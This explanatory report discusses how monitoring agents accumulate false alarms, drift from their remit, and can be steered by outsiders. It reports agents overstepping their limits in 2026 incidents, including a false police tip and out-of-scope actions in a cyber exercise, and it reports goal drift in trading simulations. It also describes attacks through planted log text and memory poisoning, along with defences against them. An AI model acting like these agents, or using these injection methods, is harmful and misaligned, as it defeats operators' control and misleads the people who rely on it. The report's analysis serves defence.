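| 20 | 18% | 73 | 1% | 75% |
| 50 | 39% | 183 | 0.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 365 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 200 | 87% | 730 | 0.1% | 46% |

Adding 180 metrics makes the agent worse at monitoring the original 20. If it applies the same stricter threshold to all 200, its chance of catching a critical flaw falls from 75% to less than 50%.

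Metrics are rarely independent. One outage or harmless blip can affect downtime, help-desk tickets and the supplier's status page together. When metrics tend to move together, the false alarms fall on fewer days, but their total number stays the same because each metric still raises one on 1% of days. An agent can use this overlap by testing related metrics as a group. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, combined metrics into five scores and looked for unusual combinations, and false positives fell from 4.5% with fixed thresholds to 0.9%. That result averages only ten simulated runs, so it is weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

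New metrics also have no history. Suppose the agent raises an alarm whenever today's value is higher than all n previous daily values. If nothing has changed, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). For a metric the agent added a week ago, that is one in eight. Reaching the 0.1% in the table's last row this way would take 999 days of history. The agent can do better by assuming a particular distribution, but a week of data is too little to check that assumption.

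For the people receiving alerts, the share that are false matters more than the number of false alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for setting alarm thresholds, calls this share the more relevant question in practice, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for watching many data streams, takes a similar view. Statisticians call the expected share the false discovery rate (FDR). Suppose the hospital's 20 metrics catch 24 real problems a year at a = 1% and raise 73 false alarms, so about a quarter of the alerts are real. If 180 more metrics catch another 12 problems, 36 of the team's 766 alerts are real, or about 5%.

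### When people stop reading

People respond less to each alert as they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, examined how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automated reminders. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and it also fell as the share of repeats rose. They did not become less responsive to a new alert simply because time had passed. This suggests that an operator can limit the drop in response by controlling the number of alerts and how often they repeat.

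Security teams report worse figures. In a 2025 Prophet Security survey of 282 security leaders, the average organisation received 960 alerts a day and never investigated 40% of them. About 60% of respondents said their team had ignored an alert that later proved critical. Respondents were estimating their own behaviour, and Prophet, which sells AI software for investigating alerts, benefits if the problem looks large, but even a much lower figure would matter here.

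An agent with a wider remit can therefore find more problems and still leave the team knowing about fewer. Suppose the hospital's team follows up 90% of alerts when a quarter of them are real, and 50% when 5% are. It would then learn of about 22 of the 24 real problems found with 20 metrics, but only 18 of the 36 found with 200. I made up the follow-up rates, but the arithmetic shows why an operator should measure how often people act on the reports they already get before accepting an expansion.

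### A budget for new tests

A limit of, say, 25 metrics would control false alarms, but it would be the same for an agent with a good record as for one that adds useless metrics. Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, devised an error budget that depends on results. An investigator starts with a small allowance for error, risks part of it on each test, and regains some with each discovery. An investigator who keeps making discoveries can therefore keep testing.

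The method needs a p-value for each test, which is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong if there is no real effect. The hospital's agent, for example, could test whether a proposed metric gives warning of real incidents. It would compare the metric's values on days before incidents with its values on other days, then shuffle the labels thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large. If 2% of shuffles do, the p-value is 2%.

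Let W be the current budget. The procedure has four steps.

1. Before seeing the result, the agent picks a threshold a for the test, small enough that a/(1 − a) is no more than W.
2. It runs the test and gets a p-value.
3. If the p-value is at or below a, the test counts as a discovery and W rises by a fixed reward, ω.
4. Otherwise W falls by a/(1 − a).

For a target error rate of 5%, the starting budget can be 4.75% and the reward 5%. The table shows a hypothetical run in which the agent risks half its budget on each of five proposed metrics.

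| Proposed metric | Budget before | Threshold | p-value | Result | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's share price | 4.75% | 2.32% | 30% | Dropped | 2.38% |
| Supplier's job adverts for support staff | 2.38% | 1.17% | 2% | Dropped | 1.19% |
| Days since the last software update | 1.19% | 0.59% | 0.1% | Kept | 6.19% |
| Complaints on user forums | 6.19% | 3.00% | 2% | Kept | 11.19% |
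| Length of the supplier's release notes | 11.19% | 5.30% | 40% | Dropped | 5.59% |

A fixed 5% threshold would have kept the job adverts as well. They had the same p-value as the forum complaints, and the agent dropped them only because it tested them when its budget was low. The outcome therefore depends on the order of testing, which rewards an agent for trying its most promising ideas first but can look arbitrary to an operator.

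Foster and Stine prove that the procedure keeps the mFDR at or below the target. The mFDR is roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. (The formula adds a constant to the denominator, which is 0.95 in this example.) This guarantee is weaker than one on the FDR, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. For example, an agent might make one false discovery half the time and 99 true ones the other half. Its FDR is 50%, since everything it reports is wrong half the time. Its mFDR is about 1%, because it averages half a false discovery out of 50 discoveries. *SAFFRON* (2018) explains that the original method can't guarantee FDR control when each threshold is a fraction of the current budget, as in the table. Later variants can, if the p-values are independent.

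The proof assumes that a useless metric passes a test at threshold a with probability at most a, whatever happened in earlier tests. An agent can easily break this assumption without meaning to. If it reads the incident log, notices that complaints rose before the last three outages, and then tests complaints on the same log, the p-value will be far too low. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) addresses this problem for AI systems that do scientific research. Sargsyan's software prevents an agent from running a test without updating the budget. A separate component removes the test data from the environment where the agent's code runs, although the main program did not yet use it. In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, LORD, a method related to alpha-investing, kept the false discovery rate near 1%, compared with 41% for a fixed 5% threshold.

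The budget also doesn't account for whether a discovery is useful. An agent could earn many rewards by confirming that help-desk tickets rise during outages, then spend them on testing speculative metrics. The obvious discoveries would keep the overall share of false ones within the target, even if many of the speculative ones were false. An operator can prevent this by deciding which kinds of test earn a reward.

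### Watching for rare events

The run above tests each metric once, before it joins the list. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of budget to the alarms, treating every new value of a metric as a test of whether something is wrong.

This exposes a weakness in alpha-investing. Real anomalies usually make up less than 1% of observations, so the system keeps using up its budget without replenishing it. An agent that risks half its budget on each test would reduce it to 0.005% after ten tests without a discovery, and after a quiet month it could miss a disaster. Researchers call this alpha-death. Risking less on each test delays it, but in the standard methods the threshold still shrinks towards zero until the agent makes a discovery.

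Rebjock and colleagues solve this by multiplying the weight of past alarms by a factor δ, slightly below 1, at every step. With δ = 0.99, an alarm from 100 observations ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. The system controls the share of false alarms among recent ones. Its threshold never falls below αη(1 − δ), where α is the target rate and η is a small constant, so a strong enough signal still sets off the alarm no matter how long nothing has happened.

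In simulations of 20,000 observations each, the standard methods stopped finding anything as anomalies became rare. The methods with forgetting still caught a substantial share, but with a higher proportion of false alarms among the very rarest events. On real server data, where about 4% of time points were anomalous, neither type of method met the ordinary false discovery rate (FDR) target very precisely, but both controlled the FDR with forgetting much better.

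These methods let the operator choose an acceptable share of false alarms in advance, without needing past incidents labelled by hand. That is useful for a metric an agent has just added, since nobody has labelled anything for it yet. The methods don't make the detector itself more accurate. Rebjock and colleagues found that theirs offered about the same trade-off between missed problems and false alarms as a well-chosen fixed threshold.

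Later work applies the mathematics to tasks closer to a monitoring agent's job. *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) uses the same forgetting rule for sensor alarms. In *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025), the system gets back the budget it used on a test once someone confirms that the alarm was real. A hospital team could give this feedback by marking each report as useful or not, and the agent's freedom would then depend partly on its readers' judgment. *e-GAI* (2025) is stricter, because its budget only shrinks, even when the system makes discoveries.

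*Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) covers the case where new tasks keep arriving and each one produces data over time. It is mainly for companies that compare two versions of a product, but an agent that keeps adding metrics is in much the same position. At each decision point, the investigator can reach a conclusion, keep collecting data, or drop the task. Waiting doesn't count as an error, and a discovery in one task immediately frees budget for the others. An agent using these rules could try out a proposed metric without sending anyone an alert, and drop it if it found nothing.

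An agent can also apply an error budget to changes in its own instructions, memory and tools. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) studied agents that repeatedly propose such changes and test them on sample tasks in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. When an agent accepted any change that raised its score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes made it worse, because a change can score well by luck, especially when the agent reuses the same sample tasks.

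The TRUST method sets a total error budget for the whole series of changes and requires stronger evidence when little of the budget remains. A language model sets how much of the budget to risk on each proposal, based on the proposal and its history. The share of accepted changes that were harmful fell to 2.78%, and the agents' final scores were higher than under the other statistical methods tested. The largest drop in performance along the way averaged 0.047 percentage points, compared with 4.963 under the obvious rule.

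These agents were answering questions and writing code, so the researchers could score every change against known answers within minutes. A monitoring agent can find out whether a new metric helps only after real incidents. At two incidents a month, the hospital's agent would need about two years to collect 50.

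## How reasonable additions add up to mission drift

Mission drift is movement away from an agent's original purpose through additions that each looked reasonable. It can happen even when the agent passes every statistical test, because an error budget can show whether a new metric predicts incidents but not whether the operator cares about them. Suppose the hospital's agent starts to follow a supplier's finances because the supplier had an outage after cutting its support budget. The financial news mentions layoffs, so the agent starts to track job cuts, and then social-media posts by unhappy employees. Each addition is a small step from the one before, but the IT team, which asked for early warning of software trouble, now gets a daily summary of employees' complaints about their managers.

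People who build search engines faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and their version is simple enough to write as an equation.

### Searches that rewrite themselves

A search for "payroll outage" can miss a bulletin worded "salary system down". Automatic query expansion adds related words to the search to try to catch such bulletins. One common method runs the search once, picks out the most important words in the top results, and searches again with those words added.

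The search engine represents each query and each document as a vector, which here is a list of numbers with one number per word. A larger number means that the word matters more. If a person marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant, the engine can use those marks to improve the query. This is called relevance feedback, and a textbook chapter, *The Rocchio algorithm for relevance feedback* (2008), describes Rocchio's method as the classic way to do it:

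q′ = αq₀ + β · mean(R) − γ · mean(N)

Here q₀ is the original query and q′ is the new one. R is the set of documents the person marked relevant, N is the set they marked irrelevant, and "mean" is the average of the document vectors in a set. The constants α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The new query keeps some of the old one and moves towards the relevant documents and away from the irrelevant ones.

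In the automatic version, nobody marks documents, so the system assumes that its top results are relevant. It usually drops the last part of the formula because it has no documents that it knows to be irrelevant. This improves most searches. But if the top results are slightly off topic, the system adds their words to the query, and the next search finds more documents like them. Researchers call this query drift. The method was already decades old when Carpineto and Romano (2012) asked, in *A survey of automatic query expansion in information retrieval*, which problems still kept automatic expansion from routine use in large search engines.

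A monitoring agent that adds categories because of what it found yesterday is treating its own findings as evidence of what the operator wants.

### Three runs of the hospital's agent

Suppose the hospital agent's query has only two terms, "outages" and "finances", whose weights add up to 100%. On the first morning, the query is entirely about outages. After each run, the agent builds a new query that is half old query and half top results (α and β are both ½, and γ is zero). Suppose also that the weight of "finances" is always 20 percentage points higher in the results than in the query that found them, because articles about struggling suppliers tend to discuss money.

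The agent could use either yesterday's query or the original one as the "old query". If qₜ is the query on run t and dₜ is the average of that run's top results, the two rules are:

- **Latest query:** qₜ₊₁ = ½qₜ + ½dₜ
- **Anchored to the original:** qₜ₊₁ = ½q₀ + ½dₜ

The table shows the share of "finances" under each rule.

| Run | Results, latest-query rule | New query, latest-query rule | Results, anchored rule | New query, anchored rule |
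|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 35% | 17.5% |

The rules produce identical queries after one run, so an operator who tried the agent for a day would see no difference. After ten runs, 95% of the latest-query agent's search is about finances, compared with just under 20% of the anchored agent's.

Under the latest-query rule, the original query's share of the new query halves with each run. It is 50% after one run, 25% after two and about 0.1% after ten. Under the anchored rule, it is always 50%, so finances can't make up more than half of the query, even if every result is entirely financial.

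In this example the drift stops well before that limit. When the anchored query reaches 20% finances, its results are 40% financial, and half of 40% is 20%, so the query stops changing. In general, if the original makes up a share a of each new query and the results are s points further off topic than the query, the drift settles at s(1 − a)/a. With s at 20 points, an anchor of 80% limits the drift to 5 points, but an anchor of 20% lets it reach 80, which is not much better than having no anchor.

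Anchoring limits how far the agent's attention moves, but not how much it watches. The agent could add 180 metrics that are all about outages, and the team would still get too many false alarms. The limit also holds only if the software gives the original remit half the weight. A language model that reads its original instructions and a page of its own notes doesn't combine them in any fixed proportion. Repeating the remit at the start of every run is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee how much the model will rely on it.

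### When the operator's interests change

The original remit can also become outdated, and then holding the agent tightly to it does harm. *Incremental Relevance Feedback for Information Filtering* (Allan, 1996) studied this problem in filters, which apply a standing query to a stream of new documents for days or years. The experiments used 50 short queries and a large collection of documents that people had already judged relevant or irrelevant.

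In each round, the filter started from the user's original query and added at most 100 new words. It multiplied the new words' weights by 0.3 because the user's own words were generally more reliable. This worked well while the user's interest stayed the same. The filter also needed to keep some earlier judgments. With about ten new judgments per query in each round, discarding all the previous ones made the results 9–22% worse.

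Allan then simulated users whose interests changed, by starting with judgments for one query and moving to judgments for another. In one pair, the interest moved from fibre-optic technology in use to the companies that make the equipment. In a more abrupt pair, it jumped from Greenpeace's campaigns to corrupt public officials. Here the original query held the filter back. In the gradual cases, it helped to shrink the stored statistics from earlier rounds by 10% or 50% each time, so that old evidence faded. (Confusingly, the paper uses "query drift" for the user's changing interest, whereas other researchers use it for the system's mistake.)

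This is good evidence that an anchor should move when the operator's judgments change, but much weaker evidence for letting an agent move the anchor itself, because the filter learned from real people's judgments. Allan also supplied those judgments in a fixed order, so a bad query couldn't affect which documents the filter learned from next. Allan leaves that feedback loop, which causes the drift in the hospital example, for later work.

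### Goal drift over long histories

Language-model agents can drift from their original instructions even when those instructions remain in their context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had models manage a portfolio for an imaginary investment firm. The agent's standing instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the companies' carbon emissions. Each stock served one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. They tested four models, with 20 random variations of each setting and histories of more than 100,000 tokens.

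The researchers first ran each agent undisturbed and recorded the share of its budget that went to the right stocks. The drift score, which can be at most 1, is how far that share fell in the test. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks when undisturbed and 60% in the test, it would score 0.2.

In one test, an agent assigned a goal of either profit or low emissions received news stories and emails that argued for the other goal but never directly told it to switch. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, and to ignore the other completely, significantly reduced the drift for every model.

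A second test is closer to a one-off lookup becoming a standing check. The agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily, as a step towards its real one, and then switch back. All the models drifted more after longer temporary phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

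Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. A monitoring agent would drift through inaction if it left a temporary check running after it was no longer needed. An operator who reviews only the agent's new additions won't catch this.

Arike and colleagues also tried to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense sentences, the models became more likely to go wrong as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that agents imitate patterns in their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

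### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with ten random variations and added models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit for lower emissions.

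The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked the newer models to continue it for ten more steps. The instructions still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which work through a problem before acting, usually identified the original goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

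In the longest version of the switching test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings. The researchers count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered the whole budget. Similarly, a monitoring agent could state its remit perfectly when asked but keep running checks that no longer belong in it.

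Clearer instructions helped some models. GPT-5 mini did consistently well when the prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget, but struggled when the prompt didn't. However, a model's tendency to follow its standing instructions over a user's conflicting request was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test but still adopted the drifted history.

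### What this means for an agent with notes

The hospital's agent starts each run in a new session, so it reads notes instead of a 100,000-token transcript. That probably helps, because notes contain fewer examples of past behaviour to imitate. But notes can also lose the reasons for a decision. After a few rewrites, "Looked at the supplier's finances because of Tuesday's outage" can become "check supplier finances", and the agent can no longer tell from the note when to stop. Neither trading study tested saved notes, so we don't know which effect is larger.

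The inheritance result applies most directly when a vendor upgrades the model. The new model may be much better at keeping to a remit, but it starts with notes from the old one. The upgrade therefore may not correct earlier drift, and the operator should review the notes at the same time.

Narrowing the remit can cause a similar problem. In another test, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed their standing instructions so that the goal was low emissions, without mentioning the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched. If the hospital's team deletes "supplier finances" from the instructions but leaves a month of financial notes in memory, some agents may keep monitoring supplier finances.

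There are good reasons not to apply the trading numbers directly to monitoring. The simulated agents chose between two opposed goals, and it was always fairly clear which choice was right. A monitoring agent usually adds to its original job and rarely abandons it, so a score based on switching from one goal to another would miss most of the change. The additions compete with the original job for readers' time, since a fifth page about finances makes people less likely to read the first page about security flaws. Arike and colleagues also say that real agents are unlikely to face such stark goals or persistent pressure.

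The results also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths and messages from administrators pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered much better from an inherited history in this task than when managing a portfolio, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler. Treating the sickest first counted as drift because the score measures distance from the instruction, not whether the instruction was good. The models in both studies are now old, and there are no comparable figures for the strongest models of December 2026.

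Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied something closer to scheduled monitoring. Agents wrote programs that then ran without a model supervising each step, including one that compiled a daily report from several apps. The agents also wrote checks meant to detect problems. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an app's response meant, and counted a program as failing if its performance fell by more than half.

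In four of the five task areas, the checks missed at least half of the failures. For the daily report, checks written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed 89%. Yet when the researchers called the agent back without telling it what had changed, it repaired all the report failures that had raised no alarm. In a further test with new programs, the researchers told Codex that only its checks would call it back, and its miss rate on the daily report fell from 95% to zero. Three open models given the same instruction still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

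These programs failed because the world changed around them, whereas a drifting agent changes what it watches. But either problem can continue for a long time if the system has no effective way to notice it, and being able to fix a problem doesn't help until something prompts the agent to look for it.

### Agents that went outside their task in 2026

In the trading simulations, agents lost track of their goal. In several real incidents in 2026, agents kept pursuing their assigned goal but took actions nobody had authorised.

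Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites and services, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency involved. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

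In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the very open-ended task of making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form claiming that it might have information about a case. Fortune reported that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, The Straits Times, 2026).

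Claude's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Any remit that only lists forbidden actions has this weakness, because its author has to think of every harmful action in advance. The hospital agent's remit lists what the agent may do, so it excludes unforeseen actions by default.

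The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found more serious behaviour in a cybersecurity exercise. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents took 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and some of the actions affected real people and organisations.

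Those rates are weak evidence of how often a monitoring agent would overstep. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and the task was to break into a simulated network. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the agents did what people had asked, and that talk of "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, gave more weight to the fact that agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to treat the test as typical, but Hobbhahn's still matters to an operator because a monitoring agent can also be denied access to a useful source.

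None of these incidents is mission drift in the sense used here, because none developed through a series of small additions to a remit. In its September assessment of four earlier incidents, Anthropic concluded that the models pursued only the exercises they had been given, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. An operator who asked such an agent about its goal would have got the right answer. Overreach can still lead to drift if the agent saves the result, for example by recording a customer forum it had no permission to read as a good source.

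### Telling learning from drift

Some people would object that much of what looks like drift is useful learning. The IT team wrote its remit before it knew that six suppliers shared the same free software component. An agent that starts to watch the component arguably follows the team's purpose more closely than the team's own list does. A filter that kept to its original query served users badly once their interests changed, and many of the programs in the November study failed because they hadn't adapted to changes in the world.

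Better judgement in newer models is a good reason to let an agent propose more changes and make more of the harmless ones, but a much weaker reason to drop the comparison with the original remit. Newer models resist pressure that badly affected the models of 2024, and a model that correctly infers what the team wants can handle cases the team never thought of, so it is reasonable to expect them to need fewer rules. But several models in the inheritance tests knew the right goal and still didn't act on it. An agent can also be right about what would help the team and wrong about whether it has permission, as it would be if it read patients' messages to find early signs of an outage.

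Whether a particular change is learning or drift is partly an empirical question, and the source of the agent's evidence is a useful clue. If the agent added supplier finances because the team marked three financial reports as helpful, it was responding to the people it works for. But if its own searches kept finding financial news and it added them for that reason, it was acting like the search engine when it treats its top results as relevant.

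A more direct test is to run a second copy of the agent each morning with the original instructions and no notes. On 20 mornings when the two reports differ, the team reads them unlabelled and picks the one that gives better warning of trouble with the hospital's software. If the notes made no difference to quality, the agent with notes would win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time. Winning that many would therefore be good evidence that the agent had learned, and the team could get this evidence in about a month, instead of waiting two years for 50 incidents. If the team picked the more interesting report instead, the agent could win by drifting towards gossip.

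The operator could also start several copies with the same remit and give them the same month of material in different orders. Copies that are learning something real about the suppliers should end up watching roughly the same things. If one ends up following finances, another staff complaints and a third data-protection lawsuits, the additions probably depend on what each copy read first. Agreement between the copies is less informative than disagreement, because copies of one model share the same biases and could all drift in the same direction.

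Finally, the operator can check whether the agent drops an addition once the reason for it is gone. If the agent began to follow a supplier's finances because of a rumoured bankruptcy, it should stop, or at least ask whether to continue, once a new owner has paid the debts. Both trading studies suggest that agents are weakest at this, since they were better at making the right new purchases than at selling what they no longer needed.

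## How attention can be steered by outsiders or by the agent itself

A monitoring agent decides what to add to its remit partly based on what it has noticed, so anything that changes what it notices can change its remit. Outsiders can plant or repeat information to make a topic look important. The agent can also mislead itself, because it finds more in the places it searches more and may take that as a reason to search them again. Its reports also influence what the operator considers important, and so what the operator asks for next. These are all forms of salience manipulation, which means changing what an agent or its operator treats as important by planting, flooding or selecting information, with or without bad intent.

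### False explanations in server records

Agents that look after computer systems rely on telemetry, the logs and measurements that software produces as it runs. Outsiders write some of this data, though it looks internal. For example, when a visitor's request fails, the server may log part of what the visitor typed.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether planted text could mislead an agent. The text gave a plausible but false explanation for an error and proposed a harmful repair, such as reverting a program to a version with known security flaws. They tested every combination of three simulated web services, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs five times, for a total of 180 trials. The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of them.

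Direct commands did much worse than the false explanations. The researchers tried ten standard commands for overriding an agent's instructions in their place, and none worked. In just over half of those trials, the agent recognised the text as malicious. Security filters look for commands, so they caught few of the false explanations. Two of the three filters tested missed them all, and the third caught 15%.

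One of the smaller tests comes closest to scheduled monitoring, because the agent woke without an alarm and had to look for anomalies itself. Even with the most resistant combination of agent and model, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs. It worked somewhat less well against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o, and both models are now old. The planted entries also looked out of place, since server logs don't normally contain repair advice, so I expect the strongest models of December 2026 to catch more of them. But there are no comparable figures for those models.

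These attacks changed what the agents did. The study didn't test whether such attacks could change what an agent watches, but an agent that accepts a false explanation for an outage could probably also accept a false reason to follow a new website.

False records can make an agent neglect things too. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. Someone submits false failure reports about secure libraries, and the agent starts to recommend a malicious one instead. A supplier that wanted less scrutiny from the hospital could similarly mark every outage on its status page as resolved within minutes. The paper recommends checking whether a single source supplies most of the evidence, such as 90% of the bad results for one tool. That check is easy to run, but it won't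 catch someone who spreads the false reports over many accounts.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence called AIOpsShield. Before deploying the agent, the operator sends harmless marked text through the service and notes where it appears in the records. Software then replaces any text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User 12", before the agent reads it. People can still see the originals. The defence stopped every attack in the main experiment. In 36 trials with real faults and no attack, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it.

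This works because an agent can usually diagnose a server without knowing what visitors typed. The hospital's agent could use the same method to count failed logins or help-desk tickets, but not for the suppliers' security bulletins, where the outsider's text is the information it needs.

### Planted memories

A false claim does more lasting damage once the agent saves it. Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store misleading information that affects its later work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The benchmark has 3,240 cases in which the agent reads planted text in a document, email or web page during ordinary work. The researchers checked whether the agent saved the planted claim and whether a later session acted on it.

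On average, OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of tests and Hermes in 67%. Saved content affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to design, since Hermes saved information more readily and loaded its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searched its memory only when the agent chose to. So the features that help an agent learn from experience also make it easier to mislead.

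Repetition was particularly effective. When an agent's history gets too long, the model condenses it into notes, and it tends to treat repeated claims as important. OpenClaw saved repeated claims in 45% of tests and Hermes in 85%. If we multiply these rates by how often saved claims affected a later session, repetition influenced later sessions in about 5% of all such tests on OpenClaw and 60% on Hermes. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because frequent mentions are also an obvious reason to add a topic. If the hospital's agent adds a category when ten articles mention it, an outsider could expand the agent's remit by publishing ten articles.

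The best of the four filters in the study caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable signs of manipulation, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Retraining helped little overall. The exact rates may not carry over to real deployments, because the study used only one model, and in the email, Slack and web cases the agent received the planted text as a labelled block instead of fetching it.

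*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed the effects of planted information for longer, across sequences of email, banking, travel and Slack tasks. It tested agents with five memory systems and planted an instruction by changing one tool result in the first session. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Tuning the planted text to each system raised the range to 30–71%.

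Planted information could also spread. An agent that acted on a false note sometimes recorded its own action as a new note, and later sessions found both. Yang and colleagues suggest that the additional notes make the instruction look like an established practice. An operator who deletes the original note may therefore leave the later ones in place.

The planted instruction had less effect when the agents started with about 50 ordinary earlier conversations in memory. It then influenced at most 5% of later tasks, and none with one memory system. But with the worst-affected system, it still influenced at least one later task in 45% of runs. Even a low rate per task matters to an operator whose agent runs every morning for a year, because the instruction has many chances to influence it.

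### Companies that want assistants to remember them

Outsiders already try to steer AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to plant content in an assistant's memory. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, and some of these buttons also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in finance, health, law and other industries, and one sold security products. Free tools made the buttons easy to add.

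Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many worked. It found that effectiveness differed between assistants and changed over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. The study is good evidence that ordinary companies have a motive to influence what AI systems trust, but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

A monitoring agent could be affected even if it never visits such a page. Suppose a member of the hospital's team clicks a supplier's summary button while using the same agent in a chat, and the agent saves the supplier's website as an authoritative source. If scheduled runs load the same memory, the agent may give the supplier's account of an outage more weight than the complaints in help-desk tickets when it runs its check the next morning. Microsoft adds that trust in a website may extend to its comments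 and forums, where anyone can post.

### Checking where a reason came from

One possible rule is that text that outsiders can write must never trigger an expansion. This would prevent the worst cases, but applied literally it would also prevent most learning, because outsiders write nearly everything the hospital's agent reads. For example, a supplier's bulletin may be the only place that names a vulnerable software component.

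A more practical version lets outside text provide facts but not permission. The agent can report the warning about the component the same day, under its existing "security flaws" category, and propose to monitor the component from then on. The proposal takes effect only if it is supported by a source the supplier doesn't control, such as the hospital's inventory of installed software or a team member's approval.

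The agent also has to know who wrote what. Dash and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably keep track of this once text from several sources is mixed in its context, and they recommend that software record the origin of every memory entry. They didn't test this, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that there has been little dedicated work on defences against memory poisoning. A simple record of origin could also be wrong, because clicking one of the summary buttons puts the company's words where the user's own would normally go, and the record would attribute them to the user. It is safer for the agent to ask the team to confirm changes to its remit somewhere other than the chat.

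A second rule is that a new source doesn't count until independent evidence confirms what it reports. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being wrong about a supplier's outage. If two sources err independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the second copied the first, that chance is still 10%. Five news sites that repeat one press release should therefore count as one source, so the agent shouldn't simply count mentions.

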